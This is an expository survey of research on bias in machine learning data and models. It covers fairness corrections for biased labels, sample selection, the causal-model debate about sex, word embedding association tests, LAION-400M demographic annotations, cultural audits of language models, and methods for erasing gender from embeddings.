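If outside evidence shows that the groups are alike, some corrections provably work. Blum and Stangl consider an employer with accurate data on an advantaged group and biased data on a disadvantaged one. They assume that both groups contain the same share of qualified people and that the best possible model is wrong equally often about each. In the biased data, some qualified members of the disadvantaged group are missing and others are labeled "unqualified".

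Suppose the best model would accept 300 disadvantaged applicants, of whom 200 are qualified and 100 are not. If two thirds of the qualified applicants are missing from the data, about 67 remain, alongside the 100 unqualified ones. Rejecting all of these applicants now produces fewer errors on this data than accepting them, so ordinary training produces a model that rejects the whole group.

Blum and Stangl train the model under a constraint called equal opportunity, which requires it to accept the same share of qualified people in each group, or equivalently to have equal false negative rates. This works for two reasons. First, the best model satisfies the constraint even on the biased data. Qualified people go missing or get the wrong label at random, so the model accepts the same share of those still recorded as qualified. Second, a model that rejected every disadvantaged applicant would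 have to reject every advantaged applicant too, which would cause many errors in the accurate part of the data.

The best model wins if two conditions hold:

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₁(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₀] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₀ − ηβ₁(1 − 2ν)] > 0

Here r is the disadvantaged group's share of the population and η is the best model's error rate. For members of that group, β₁ is the chance that a qualified person's record stays in the data, β₀ is the same chance for an unqualified person, and ν is the chance that a qualified person gets the wrong label. If the first condition fails, training produces a model that rejects everyone. If the second fails, the model accepts everyone. In the example above, η and β₁ are both one third, and the conditions hold as long as the disadvantaged group makes up less than three quarters of the population. Whenever the group makes up a quarter or less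 of the population and η is below one third, equal opportunity works for any amount of bias short of erasing all the group's qualified people.

Other remedies work less often in Blum and Stangl's model:

| Remedy | Missing people only | Wrong labels only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal opportunity | Works under the conditions above | Works under the conditions above | Works under the conditions above |
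| Equalized odds | Works under the same conditions | Fails | Fails |
| Reweighting | Works | Works | Fails |

Reweighting here means giving qualified members of the disadvantaged group more weight until their share matches the other group's. This can fail when some people are missing from the data and others are mislabelled. Suppose the disadvantaged group has 1,200 people, of whom 300 are qualified, the same share as in the advantaged group. Two thirds of the unqualified people are missing from the data, which leaves 300, and half of the qualified people are labelled "unqualified". The data now contain 600 people, of whom 150 are labelled "qualified". That is still a quarter, so reweighting changes nothing. But because half of the truly qualified people are labelled "unqualified", a model fits the labels equally well whether it accepts or rejects the truly qualified people. With slightly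 more mislabelling, the model would reject them all.

Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, explain why recovery is possible. Several common models of bias change everyone's apparent chance of being qualified but preserve the ranking of people within each group, so a correction only has to move each group's cut-off. They prove that Blum and Stangl's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient in the original setting, and they extend the result to other data, for example by letting the model decline to decide uncertain cases. They also work out exactly when statistical parity succeeds, following an example from Blum and Stangl in which it fails.

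The police example fits this theory if "innocent" replaces "qualified" and group A is the disadvantaged group. If 100 of group A's records are false, one in eight of its innocent people has the wrong label. Blum and Stangl's version of reweighting would count each person in group A without a record about 1.7 times, which lowers the group's offending rate in the data to the correct 20%. But using the theorem to correct the data requires knowing what is wrong with them. If the records are accurate, or if the police missed 100 offenders in group B, the true rate in group A is 30% and the same calculation introduces an error of ten percentage points.

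The false records must also be spread randomly among group A's innocent people. If the police make most of their mistakes in one district, living there predicts having a record, and the model may learn to flag innocent residents. Sharma and Deshpande acknowledge that their simple models do not faithfully represent real historical and cultural biases. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) describes a way to test corrections by starting with data treated as true, deleting some of the minority group's positive examples, and checking whether the correction recovers the best model. The researcher chooses the bias in this test, and a real dataset may contain a different one.

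Correct labels and balanced counts do not guarantee equal error rates. Sharma and colleagues derive three conditions under which the most accurate model will also be fair when features follow a bell curve. Joint balancing meets only the condition on counts. The other two require the features to separate positive from negative cases equally well in each group. Suppose half of each group is qualified, and qualified people score on average two standard deviations higher than unqualified people in one group but only one standard deviation higher in the other. The most accurate cut-offs then accept 84% of qualified people in the first group and 69% in the second. Sharma and colleagues add that Kamiran and Calders's reweighting still performs well on standard benchmarks.

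### People missing from the records

Bias can also arise when every label is correct but the data leave out people whom an earlier decision-maker never selected. A bank can train a repayment model only on the applicants it approved, yet it uses the model on everyone who applies. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, show that a model can satisfy a fairness metric on the people in the data and violate it on the people it is used on.

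Suppose two groups each contain 100 creditworthy applicants, 50 with high scores and 50 with low scores. The bank has lent to all 100 in the group it favours. In the other group, it has lent to the 50 with high scores but to only 10 with low scores. A model that accepts only high scorers would treat the groups equally, accepting half of the creditworthy applicants in each. Among the applicants in the bank's loan records, however, it accepts 50 of 100 in the favoured group and 50 of 60 in the other, so it seems to favour the group the bank treated worse. A developer could equalise these rates by accepting only 30 of the other group's high scorers, since 30 of 60 is also half. Loans would then go to 50% of all creditworthy applicants in the favoured group and 30% in the other.

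Kallus and Zhou call this difference in past treatment "disparate benefit of the doubt". They looked for its effects in records from New York's stop-and-frisk programme, under which the police stopped, questioned and searched people on the street. They trained a model to predict who was carrying a weapon and adjusted it until, among the people the police had stopped, it targeted the same share of innocent people in every racial group. Then they estimated how the model would perform across the whole city.

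| Innocent people wrongly targeted | After equalising this rate only | After equalising both error rates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every group, among people the police stopped | 11% | 14% |
| White, citywide | 11% | 15% |
| Black, citywide | 14% | 17% |
| Black Hispanic, citywide | 15% | 19% |
| White Hispanic, citywide | 20% | 22% |
| Other, citywide | 16% | 17% |

To make the citywide estimates, Kallus and Zhou gave more weight to records of people from groups and police precincts that were rare among the stops but common in the city. Developers can use the same weights to correct the fairness adjustment. This requires data on people the police never stopped, which here came from a census survey, and recorded features that capture everything that influenced both the stops and the outcomes. Kallus and Zhou also assumed that, within a precinct and racial group, people the police stopped resembled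 everyone else in all other recorded features. Those features include the reasons officers gave for suspicion, so the assumption is doubtful and the citywide percentages are rough.

### Biased decisions that do not produce a biased model

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) shows that biased data can have the opposite effect to the one suggested by the common phrase "bias in, bias out". Its main example, also about police searches, depends on officers using information that is never recorded, such as how someone behaved.

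Suppose 100 white and 100 Black pedestrians look identical in the data. In each group, 20 behave suspiciously, and 10 of those carry contraband. Four of the other 80 also carry it, so the true rate of carrying contraband is 14% in both groups. Officers search every Black pedestrian but only the white pedestrians who behave suspiciously. What a model learns from these records depends on what the developer trains it to predict.

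| Prediction | Training data | White pedestrians | Black pedestrians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the person has contraband | People the police searched | 50% | 14% |
| Whether an officer would search the person | Everyone | 20% | 100% |
| Whether an officer would find contraband, counting "no search" as "none" | Everyone | 10% | 14% |

In the first row, the model gives white pedestrians a much higher risk because the police searched only the most suspicious of them. The more biased the officers are against a group, the more favourable the model becomes to that group, an effect Rambachan and Roth call bias reversal. In the other two rows, the officers' bias affects the label itself, so the model reproduces it. The same applies to hiring. If managers demand more of Black applicants, the few they hire may be unusually good in ways that no CV records. A model that predicts performance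 from data on employees will then rate Black applicants more highly, while one that predicts the managers' decisions will rate them lower.

Rambachan and Roth tested this with stop-and-frisk data from 2008 to 2013, which cover more than 350,000 searches. They simulated different levels of police bias by treating some searches as if they had not happened. As the simulated bias against Black people increased, fewer of them ranked in the top half of predicted risk when the model predicted contraband among people the police had searched, but more of them did when it predicted either of the other labels.

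The result assumes that officers honestly record what they find. If they plant evidence on Black pedestrians or ignore what they find on white ones, the labels are biased too. Bias reversal also does not mean that a model is fair, since the 50% and 14% in the example are misleading estimates of two equal risks.

Kallus and Zhou find that past prejudice persists, while Rambachan and Roth find that it can reverse. The two studies ask somewhat different questions, since only Kallus and Zhou adjust their model for fairness. They also make opposite assumptions about how the police chose people. Kallus and Zhou assume that the recorded features capture everything relevant to that choice, whereas the reversal that Rambachan and Roth describe requires officers to have acted on something unrecorded. An analyst cannot tell from the records which assumption is right, because the records don't show what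 unrecorded information officers used, if any.

### Whether sex can change while everything else stays the same

People can disagree about which differences count as bias even when the records are accurate and complete. In one case from the 1970s, Berkeley's graduate school accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. Within departments, however, women were accepted at about the same rate as men, and sometimes at a slightly higher one. Women had applied more often to departments with many applicants for each place. People who accept these figures can still disagree about whether the overall gap was unfair.

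According to *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022), some researchers turned to causal models because statistical metrics cannot show how features such as sex, department and admission are connected. In the approach of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a diagram has an arrow from sex to department, another from department to admission, and a third directly from sex to admission. Pearl treats the direct arrow as a representation of intentional discrimination. To measure it for the mathematics department, one would compare two hypothetical situations:

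direct effect = P(admitted | do(female), do(maths)) − P(admitted | do(male), do(maths))

The "do" means setting a feature to some value instead of observing it. Here, everyone would have to apply to mathematics, first with "female" and then with "male" on the form. Counterfactual fairness, a related standard, requires that a person would have received the same decision if they had belonged to another group. In Pearl's models, changing a person's sex also changes whatever sex causes, unless the researcher holds those effects fixed.

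Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to modularity, an assumption behind these calculations. Under modularity, each arrow in a causal diagram stands for a separate mechanism, so a researcher can change one without changing the others. This works for a cause and an effect that exist independently, such as a thrown stone and a broken window. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that it does not work when one thing is part of what makes the other what it is, a relation they call constitutive. For example, two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom make up a water molecule rather than cause it, so removing a hydrogen atom leaves no water to study.

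Their main analogy is religion. A diagram might show "Catholic" as the cause of believing in the resurrection and attending Sunday Mass. Under modularity, a researcher could then replace Sunday Mass with Saturday synagogue services for all Catholics and assume that being Catholic kept its meaning and its other effects. Individual Catholics can skip Mass or reject the Pope's authority, but these beliefs and practices are part of what Catholicism is, so a world without them would have a different religion.

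Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think sex as a social category works in a similar way. People regard mathematics as a male subject, and this affects both who applies and what it means to be a woman in that society. A diagram that treats sex as a bodily trait and department choice as one of its effects therefore separates things that belong together. On this view, "the same applicant, but male" has no clear meaning. If a female applicant's choice of subject, career plans and treatment by teachers all stay the same, the imagined man has had much of a woman's social position. If they all change, he is hardly the same applicant.

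One reply from supporters of causal models is that researchers can change what a decision-maker believes about a person's sex without changing the sex itself. They can send employers identical CVs under male and female names, or change one box on an application form. This experiment is well defined and can show whether an employer treats two otherwise identical applications differently. Blum and Stangl cite field experiments in which reviewers marked down CVs from a disadvantaged group. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that people can make such changes in individual cases but dispute the usual interpretation. They argue that a woman's name brings to mind everything the employer associates with women, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of a bare trait. This is a good objection to calling the result the effect of "sex itself", but it does not undermine the finding that the name changed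 the decision, which is often what a court or an auditor needs to know.

Another reply is that researchers can study specific paths without imagining a complete change of sex. They might decide that a direct effect on admission is unfair and that an effect through department choice is acceptable, or that both are unfair. This makes their assumptions explicit, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann welcome. But the method still works only if the paths can be separated, and the data do not show which paths are fair. If mathematics departments discourage women from applying, a model that accepts the path through department choice would leave the effect of that treatment uncorrected.

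Pearl also argues that a question about an intervention can make sense even if the intervention is impossible in practice. According to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, this view is shared by Clark and Madelyn Glymour, who wrote the 2014 commentary *Race and Sex Are Causes*. Pearl's argument answers the objection that nobody can assign people a sex at random, but not Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection that the intervention may change the category it is supposed to study.

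Their own proposal is to draw diagrams of what a category consists of and then debate which practices based on it are wrong. However, they leave open how to decide whether a feature is constitutive of a category rather than an effect of it. Many more women study mathematics than a century ago, which could mean that the category "woman" has changed, or that it has stayed the same and one of its effects has weakened. If every correlate of sex were constitutive, nobody could ask what sex causes. Their argument is strongest for features closely tied to a group's social position, such as the subjects and careers that people expect of it, and weakest for a single decision by someone who sees a name on a form.

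Counterfactual augmentation raises the same issue in text, because it changes the group word and leaves the rest of the sentence fixed. A sentence about a female pope, for example, describes a Catholic Church with different rules, since only men can hold the office.

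## Studies of what text and image collections record about a culture

Editors who swap "he" and "she" in a corpus to change its associations first need a way to measure those associations. The best-known measure adapts a test that psychologists use on people.

### The Implicit Association Test and its version for text

The psychologist Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced the Implicit Association Test (IAT) in 1998. People taking the test sort words into categories as fast as they can by pressing one of two keys. In one round, flowers and pleasant words share a key, while insects and unpleasant words share the other. In another round, the pairings are swapped. Most people are quicker in the first round, which psychologists take as a sign that they associate flowers with pleasantness. Researchers can test for associations with race or gender by using first names instead of flowers and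 insects. Psychologists still disagree about how reliable the test is and what it reveals about a person.

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, looked for the same associations in text. Their Word Embedding Association Test replaces reaction times with the cosine similarity between embeddings. For each flower and insect, they take its average similarity to a list of pleasant words and subtract its average similarity to a list of unpleasant words. This gives each word a pleasantness score. The test then compares the two groups:

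effect size = (average score of the flowers − average score of the insects) / standard deviation of all the scores

If flowers scored 0.06 on average, insects scored −0.03 and the standard deviation was 0.06, the effect size would be 1.5. An effect size of zero would mean that flowers and insects were equally close to the pleasant words, and the maximum is 2. To test whether the gap could be due to chance, the researchers divide the same flower and insect words into two equal groups in other ways and check how often the gap is larger.

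Caliskan and colleagues used embeddings trained on about 840 billion words of web text and took their word lists from the psychological studies. Their 2016 preprint, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, gives these results:

| Association | Effect size in people | Effect size in web text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flowers with pleasant words, insects with unpleasant ones | 1.35 | 1.50 |
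| Musical instruments with pleasant words, weapons with unpleasant ones | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European American names with pleasant words, African American names with unpleasant ones | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Male words with mathematics, female words with the arts | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Male words with science, female words with the arts | 1.47 | 1.24 |

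The effects in the two columns have the same direction, but their sizes can't be compared, because one depends on how much people vary and the other on how much words vary. Caliskan and colleagues also tested the names from a field experiment in which otherwise identical CVs drew 50% more interview invitations under European American names, and found that those names were also closer to pleasant words.

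The embeddings also contained accurate information. The closeness of 50 occupations to female words had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in those jobs in American labour statistics for 2015. For first names that both sexes use, such as Kelly and Taylor, the correlation with census data was 0.84. The same kind of calculation produced a harmless preference for flowers, a racial prejudice and a labour statistic, so it cannot be used to distinguish between them.

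According to *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024), Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that the test systematically overestimates bias. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) argues that the test is not a true equivalent of the IAT, because text contains both openly stated prejudice and unconscious associations, and the test mixes the two. These objections concern the size and interpretation of the associations more than their existence. Caliskan and colleagues found similar results with a second embedding trained on news articles, and the match with labour statistics does not depend on the IAT.

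### A century of text compared with census data

In *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018) extended the comparison with job statistics back to 1910. They used nine embeddings, each trained on American English texts from one decade, and scored how close each occupation was to words for women compared with words for men. In every decade, a given score corresponded to roughly the same share of women in an occupation. As women entered more occupations between the 1950s and the 1990s, the average score also moved towards women.

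Garg and colleagues found a looser fit than Caliskan and colleagues did. In a modern news embedding, the share of women accounted for about 50% of the variation between occupations, whereas Caliskan and colleagues' correlation of 0.90 implies 81%. In the historical texts, the figure was sometimes as low as 12%. The two studies used different texts, occupations and formulas, so neither number should be given too much weight. For ethnic groups, which Garg and colleagues identified by surname, the figure was 28% for Hispanic Americans and 7% for Asian Americans. They could not study Black Americans, whose surnames overlap too much with those of white Americans.

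In every decade, occupations with equal numbers of men and women were still closer to words for men in the embeddings, so the texts did not simply record employment with random error. In the 2017 preprint of their paper, Garg and colleagues also used online workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female each occupation was. When they put these ratings and the actual shares of men and women in each occupation into one regression, the ratings still predicted the embedding's associations but the shares no longer did. The news text apparently reflected people's beliefs about occupations more closely than it reflected who worked in them, although the raters may not have been typical Americans.

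Adjectives about intelligence, such as "logical", also became more closely associated with women, especially after the 1960s, while the association between women and adjectives about appearance did not change significantly. In 1910 the adjectives closest to Asian surnames included "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel". By 1990 they included "passive" and "sensitive", so a newer stereotype had replaced the older one. Garg and colleagues caution that surviving writing from 1910 may not reflect what most people thought at the time.

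### Associations that are both accurate and harmful

Most nurses are women, so text that links "nurse" with "she" is accurate overall. The link exists partly because women were long excluded from most other professions. It is harmful when someone assumes that a particular nurse must be a woman, or that a particular man would not make a good nurse. A word embedding represents all of this with one number, so lowering that number to prevent the harmful assumption also makes the record of who worked as a nurse less accurate.

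Translation shows that the harm from an association can depend on how a system uses it. Turkish has a single pronoun, "o", for "he" and "she". In 2016, Caliskan and colleagues found that Google Translate turned "O bir doktor. O bir hemşire." into "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." Across their 50 occupations, it chose "she" about a quarter of the time, and the gender association in the embedding almost perfectly predicted the choice. A system that always chooses the likelier pronoun exaggerates even an accurate association. If 60% of the people in an occupation are women, it calls all of them "she". Its developers could offer both translations without changing the training text.

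Other associations do not help with the task at hand. Caliskan and colleagues describe a simple program that rates film reviews by adding up the pleasantness of their words. It would give a review a lower score if the actors had typically African American names, even though the names have nothing to do with whether the reviewer liked the film.

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan conclude that remedies have to fit the application. Gender associations would be harmful in software that assesses job applicants, but useful to a historian inferring from old job advertisements whether men or women did the work. They are sceptical of "debiasing" embeddings because it removes information that some users need and prejudice can return through proxies. In Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots*, Narayanan recommends treating biases as part of the language and deciding explicitly which ones are acceptable.

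### The people in LAION-400M

Image collections contain similar associations, but until recently nobody had labelled the people in a very large one. LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web. Developers have used it to train versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to draw boxes around 276.8 million people in the collection. They discarded the smallest boxes, which left about 200 million, and trained classifiers to label each person's perceived gender and race.

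About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women. White people appeared in 28%, roughly four times the share of Black people, the next largest group. In more than half of the boxes, the person's race was unclear. Girrbach and colleagues also looked at images whose captions contained any of 63 words related to crime. Compared with their share of the whole collection, men appeared 57% more often in these images and Black people 51% more often. People perceived as Middle Eastern appeared about three times as often, while white and East Asian people appeared 22% less often.

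The crime words include "arrest", "acquittal" and "prosecution", so some of these images may show lawyers, officials or victims. Word counts in text can also link a word to the wrong person. *Sexist textbooks*, an analysis of 1,255 books from 34 countries, cites "he went to the doctor", which a program counts as a link between men and the job of doctor even if the doctor is a woman. In LAION-400M, only 17% of the images with people in them show both men and women, so it is seldom necessary to work out which gender a caption's words refer to.

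### How well the data predict a model's gender bias

Girrbach and colleagues also tested how far the gender associations in the collection reappear in models. They took more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they found the images with that word in the caption, kept those that showed only women or only men, and calculated the share that showed women. To measure CLIP's bias, they adapted the embedding test to check whether each word was closer to pictures of women or of men. From Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, they collected up to 100 usable pictures of each kind of person and calculated the share that showed women.

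A straight line based on the share of women in the data predicted 57% to 71% of the variation between words in CLIP, and 63% to 64% in Stable Diffusion. This is strong evidence that the models' associations follow the data. But these percentages measure how well the line fits, not how much of the bias the data cause. If a model doubled every imbalance, a word with 55% women in the data would come out at 60%, and a word with 65% would come out at 80%. A straight line would predict that output perfectly, even though the model had exaggerated every association.

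Some of the unexplained variation may still come indirectly from the data. For example, the word "welder" might rarely appear with pictures of people but often appear near "workshop", which might accompany many pictures of men. Counting only direct pairs of words and images would miss this. The training algorithm and the order in which a model sees its examples could also matter, but researchers would have to retrain CLIP from scratch to test this. Replacing the straight line with a more flexible curve improved the prediction by only one to three percentage points.

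Measurement must also account for part of the remainder. The figure for CLIP depended on which photographs the researchers used to represent men and women, and was highest when these came from LAION-400M. The versions of Stable Diffusion in the study were trained on parts of a larger collection, LAION-5B, so the counts from LAION-400M only approximate their training data. Girrbach and colleagues could not reach a conclusion about racial bias because too few of the words appeared with people who were not white. They also did not change the data and retrain a model, as experiments with balanced image collections do.

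### Race labels as cultural judgements

To balance a collection by race, a developer has to know the race of the people in it. Girrbach and colleagues had two people label 648 of the images and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa for race was 0.654. If the eight possible labels, including "unclear", were equally common, this would mean they agreed on about 70% of the images. They often disagreed about who was white, Latino or Middle Eastern, and about who was East Asian or Southeast Asian.

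The classifier agreed with the annotators almost as well as they agreed with each other, with an average kappa of 0.638. More accurate software would not solve the problem, because there is no settled correct label for each photograph. The categories mix skin colour, geography and ethnicity, and a photograph doesn't show how a person identifies. A developer who used these labels for joint balancing would balance race only as annotators perceive it. Someone from another country might sort the same people differently and find the collection unbalanced.

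Perceived gender was easier to label. The annotators and the classifier never confused men with women, although they sometimes disagreed about whether a person's gender was visible. These labels leave out non-binary people. Girrbach and colleagues acknowledge that labelling at this scale risks making one society's norms look like objective fact.

### Cultural signals in language models

Stories and advice written by language models may contain cultural assumptions that no list of word pairs would reveal. In *Beyond Surface Cues*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for stories and news items about 18 occupations in English, French and Chinese. They extracted 4,562 "cultural markers", such as foods, festivals, places and personal names, and trained a classifier to predict which language each marker came from.

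| What the classifier saw | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| The original marker | 99% |
| An English translation | 72% |
| The translation with names masked | 56% |
| Guessing at random | 33% |

About a third of the classifier's advantage over guessing remained after both changes. Without them, an auditor could easily mistake French spelling or a Chinese surname for a deeper cultural difference. But masking names may also remove some real culture, since a story set in Beijing differs from one set in Paris partly because of the places in it. The markers came from only 6.6% of the stories and news items, so the study is better evidence of how audits can go wrong than of how much culture the models have learned.

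Feng and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell whether a story's main character was male or female, then deleted names and directly gendered words. The classifier's area under the ROC curve fell from almost 1 to 0.63 in English and 0.67 in Chinese. In French it stayed at 0.99, because adjectives and other words agree with the character's gender. Removing the same kinds of words from a French corpus would leave nearly all the information about gender in place.

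Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, compared AI models' advice with people's answers to the World Values Survey. The study gave ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on behalf of users from ten countries. Two other AI models rated the 840 answers from 1 (family and community first) to 5 (the individual first). On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than survey answers from the same countries. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. For Japan, the advice was 0.43 points less individualist than the survey answers.

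Jeripity Venkata attributes the Japanese result to outdated stereotypes in the training text. A simpler possible explanation is that the advice varied too little from country to country, which would also make it less individualist than Japan's survey score, the most individualist of the ten. The size of the average gap is also uncertain, because a point on the AI raters' scale may not equal a point on the survey's, and the two raters agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.575).

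Comparisons within the study don't require matching the two scales. When the user's stated country stayed the same, writing in the local language instead of English made Claude's advice less individualist and Gemini's more so, with no clear effect on GPT-5.4. Companies also train such models on human ratings and written principles, so the values in these answers can't come from the training text alone and are hard to trace to it. *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models* (Fenech-Borg, Lekovic-Bojovic and colleagues, 2025) attributes differences between GPT-4 and a Chinese model to the text each learned from, but a comparison of two models cannot separate the effect of the text from that of everything else the two companies did differently.

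### Why language and culture are not interchangeable

Many studies use language as a stand-in for culture because it is easy to identify. Plum, Lutgen and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning*, warn that language is part of culture but not interchangeable with it. They define culture as a continuing process in which people create and dispute social meanings, so even a single country has no fixed set of values to record. In Jeripity Venkata's audit, the prompts for Nigeria and the United States were both in English, yet the two countries differed widely in the survey.

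*Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language are stronger in more economically developed and individualistic countries* compares countries through their languages, applying the embedding test to 82 Wikipedia collections and 75 collections of web text, each in one language. But a Spanish collection includes text from Mexico, Spain and Argentina, so its score does not describe any one of those countries. The researchers also translated the word lists from English, which assumes that contrasts such as career and family mean much the same everywhere.

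A corpus with equal amounts of text in every language would therefore not be culturally balanced. It could still consist mostly of writing by educated people in a few large cities. Plum and colleagues add that some bias is desirable, in the sense of a point of view rooted in a particular culture. Someone who asks how to behave at a funeral abroad needs an answer that reflects local customs rather than an average across all cultures.

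### Whether measurable associations can be corrected

Some researchers are more optimistic about removing unwanted associations. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) presents a method that finds biases in an embedding without a researcher choosing which to look for. Crowd workers confirmed that most of the results matched human stereotypes. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) develops a way to trace an embedding's bias to its sources in the training text. Developers who can find an association, measure it and locate the documents behind it have a practical starting point for changing it.

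Other evidence also suggests that such measurements capture something real. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* describes research by Kurdi and colleagues on 20 social groups, including Muslims, Christians and professionals. Contrary to a prominent theory of stereotypes, groups more strongly associated with warmth were also more strongly associated with competence, both in embeddings and in implicit association tests on people. Girrbach and colleagues' results also give reason for optimism, because if simple counts predict most of a model's gender bias, changing those counts is a reasonable remedy to try.

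In the 2016 preprint, Caliskan and colleagues take the opposite position, that "bias is meaning" and that nobody can use language meaningfully without it. This seems too strong, because at least some associations can change while a word keeps its meaning. Garg and colleagues found that words about intelligence became more closely associated with women within a few decades, and "intelligent" still means what it did. The published version of the preprint also dropped "necessarily" from the title.

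Correction still requires a target, which measurement doesn't supply. If 80% of the people in an occupation are women, a developer could keep that share in the corpus to preserve the fact, or set it to 50% for a tool that should ignore gender. The developer could also estimate the share that would exist without past discrimination, but nobody knows what it is. Opinions about what needs correcting also change. Caliskan and colleagues found that embeddings reflect the greater stigma that people attach to mental illness than to physical illness, and they ask whether this is a prejudice and who should decide.

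## Tests of whether bias metrics measure what they claim to

Developers who have decided which associations to remove also need a metric to check whether the removal worked. Researchers first found problems with such metrics in work on word embeddings. Word embeddings are now an old technology, but similar problems affect tests of newer models.

### Removing the gender direction

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied an embedding trained on Google News articles, in which each word is represented by a list of 300 numbers. The difference between two words' lists often reflects how the words are related. For example, the difference between "man" and "woman" is close to the difference between "king" and "queen", and also to the difference between "computer programmer" and "homemaker".

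They removed such associations in three steps:

1. **Find the gender direction.** They took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and subtracted one word in each pair from the other. The ten differences vary, partly because some words have other meanings (as in "man the station"), so they calculated the single direction that accounts for most of what the differences have in common.
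2. **Neutralise.** They subtracted the gender component from each word that should be neutral, such as "nurse", and rescaled the result to its original length of 1.
3. **Equalise.** They adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that the two words differ only along the gender direction. "Babysit" is then equally close to both.

If w is a word's list of numbers and g is the gender direction, also of length 1, the second step is:

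new w = (w − (w·g)g) / ‖w − (w·g)g‖

Here w·g, the word's component along the gender direction, also served as the measure of its bias. To decide which words should keep their gender, Bolukbasi and colleagues began with 218 words that refer to gender by definition and used a classifier to extend the list to 6,449 of the embedding's 3 million words and phrases.

After the second step, the measured bias of every neutral word is exactly zero. American crowd workers also judged fewer of the embedding's top 150 "she" and "he" analogies to be stereotyped. The share that at least five out of ten workers judged stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%. The embedding did about as well as before on standard tests of word similarity.

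### Words that still clustered by gender

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, took the 500 supposedly neutral words most strongly associated with men in the original embedding and the 500 most strongly associated with women. They used a clustering program to sort the 1,000 words into two groups by similarity alone, both before and after debiasing. The groups matched the words' original gender associations with 99.9% accuracy before debiasing and 92.5% after, compared with about 50% for random sorting.

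Gonen and Goldberg found much the same in GN-GloVe, an embedding whose developers had tried to confine gender to the last number in each word's list of numbers so that users could drop that number. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words with known gender associations and used it to predict the original associations of 4,000 others.

| | Google News, original | Google News, debiased | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
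| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clustering accuracy | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy on new words | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

So much remained because removing the gender direction barely changes how similar most occupation words are to each other. If "nurse" and "receptionist" have a similarity of 0.50, and each has a component of 0.2 along the gender direction, that direction contributes only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to their similarity. Removing it and rescaling the word vectors leaves a similarity of 0.46 / 0.96, or about 0.48. The two words are still neighbours, and "nurse" also stays close to "caregiver" and "teacher". In the Google News embedding, the average component for 327 occupations was only 0.08, so the similarity between most pairs of occupations would change even less.

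Bolukbasi and colleagues had noticed this problem, which they called indirect bias. In the original embedding, "receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and they calculated that gender accounted for 67% of its similarity to "softball". Their method weakened that link, but they did not measure how much indirect bias remained overall.

Some of this clustering reflects shared topics rather than prejudice. The 1,000 words include "training camp" and "breastfeeding", which would cluster with other words about sport and childcare regardless of any correction for gender. But a CV-screening model trained on biased managers' decisions could still use words from one cluster as a proxy for gender.

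### What later erasure methods guarantee

Later methods come with proofs. *LEACE* (2023) presents a method that starts from examples labelled by group, such as biographies marked with each person's gender, instead of a few word pairs. It makes the average embedding identical in every group while changing the embeddings as little as possible:

new x = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average embedding. W rescales the data so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the part that correlates with the group, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling.

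The guarantee covers linear classifiers, which multiply each number in the embedding by a weight and add the results. On the data used to fit the method, a linear classifier trained to predict the group can do no better than one that gives everyone the same score. Every linear classifier also gives the groups the same average score, which is a form of statistical parity.

Equal average scores do not guarantee equal error rates. In a test on biographies, a linear classifier predicted people's professions from the embeddings of BERT, an early language model. Erasing gender information from the embeddings cut the typical difference between women's and men's true positive rates from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But refitting the classifier to the altered embeddings raised the difference to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the improvement.

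The guarantee also does not cover nonlinear models. Suppose an embedding is a single number that is 0 for every woman, −1 for half the men and 1 for the other half. Both groups average 0, so a linear classifier trained to predict gender gives everyone the same score. But a nonlinear classifier can identify every man by checking whether the number differs from 0. *LEACE* conjectures that blocking all nonlinear models without destroying other information is infeasible unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

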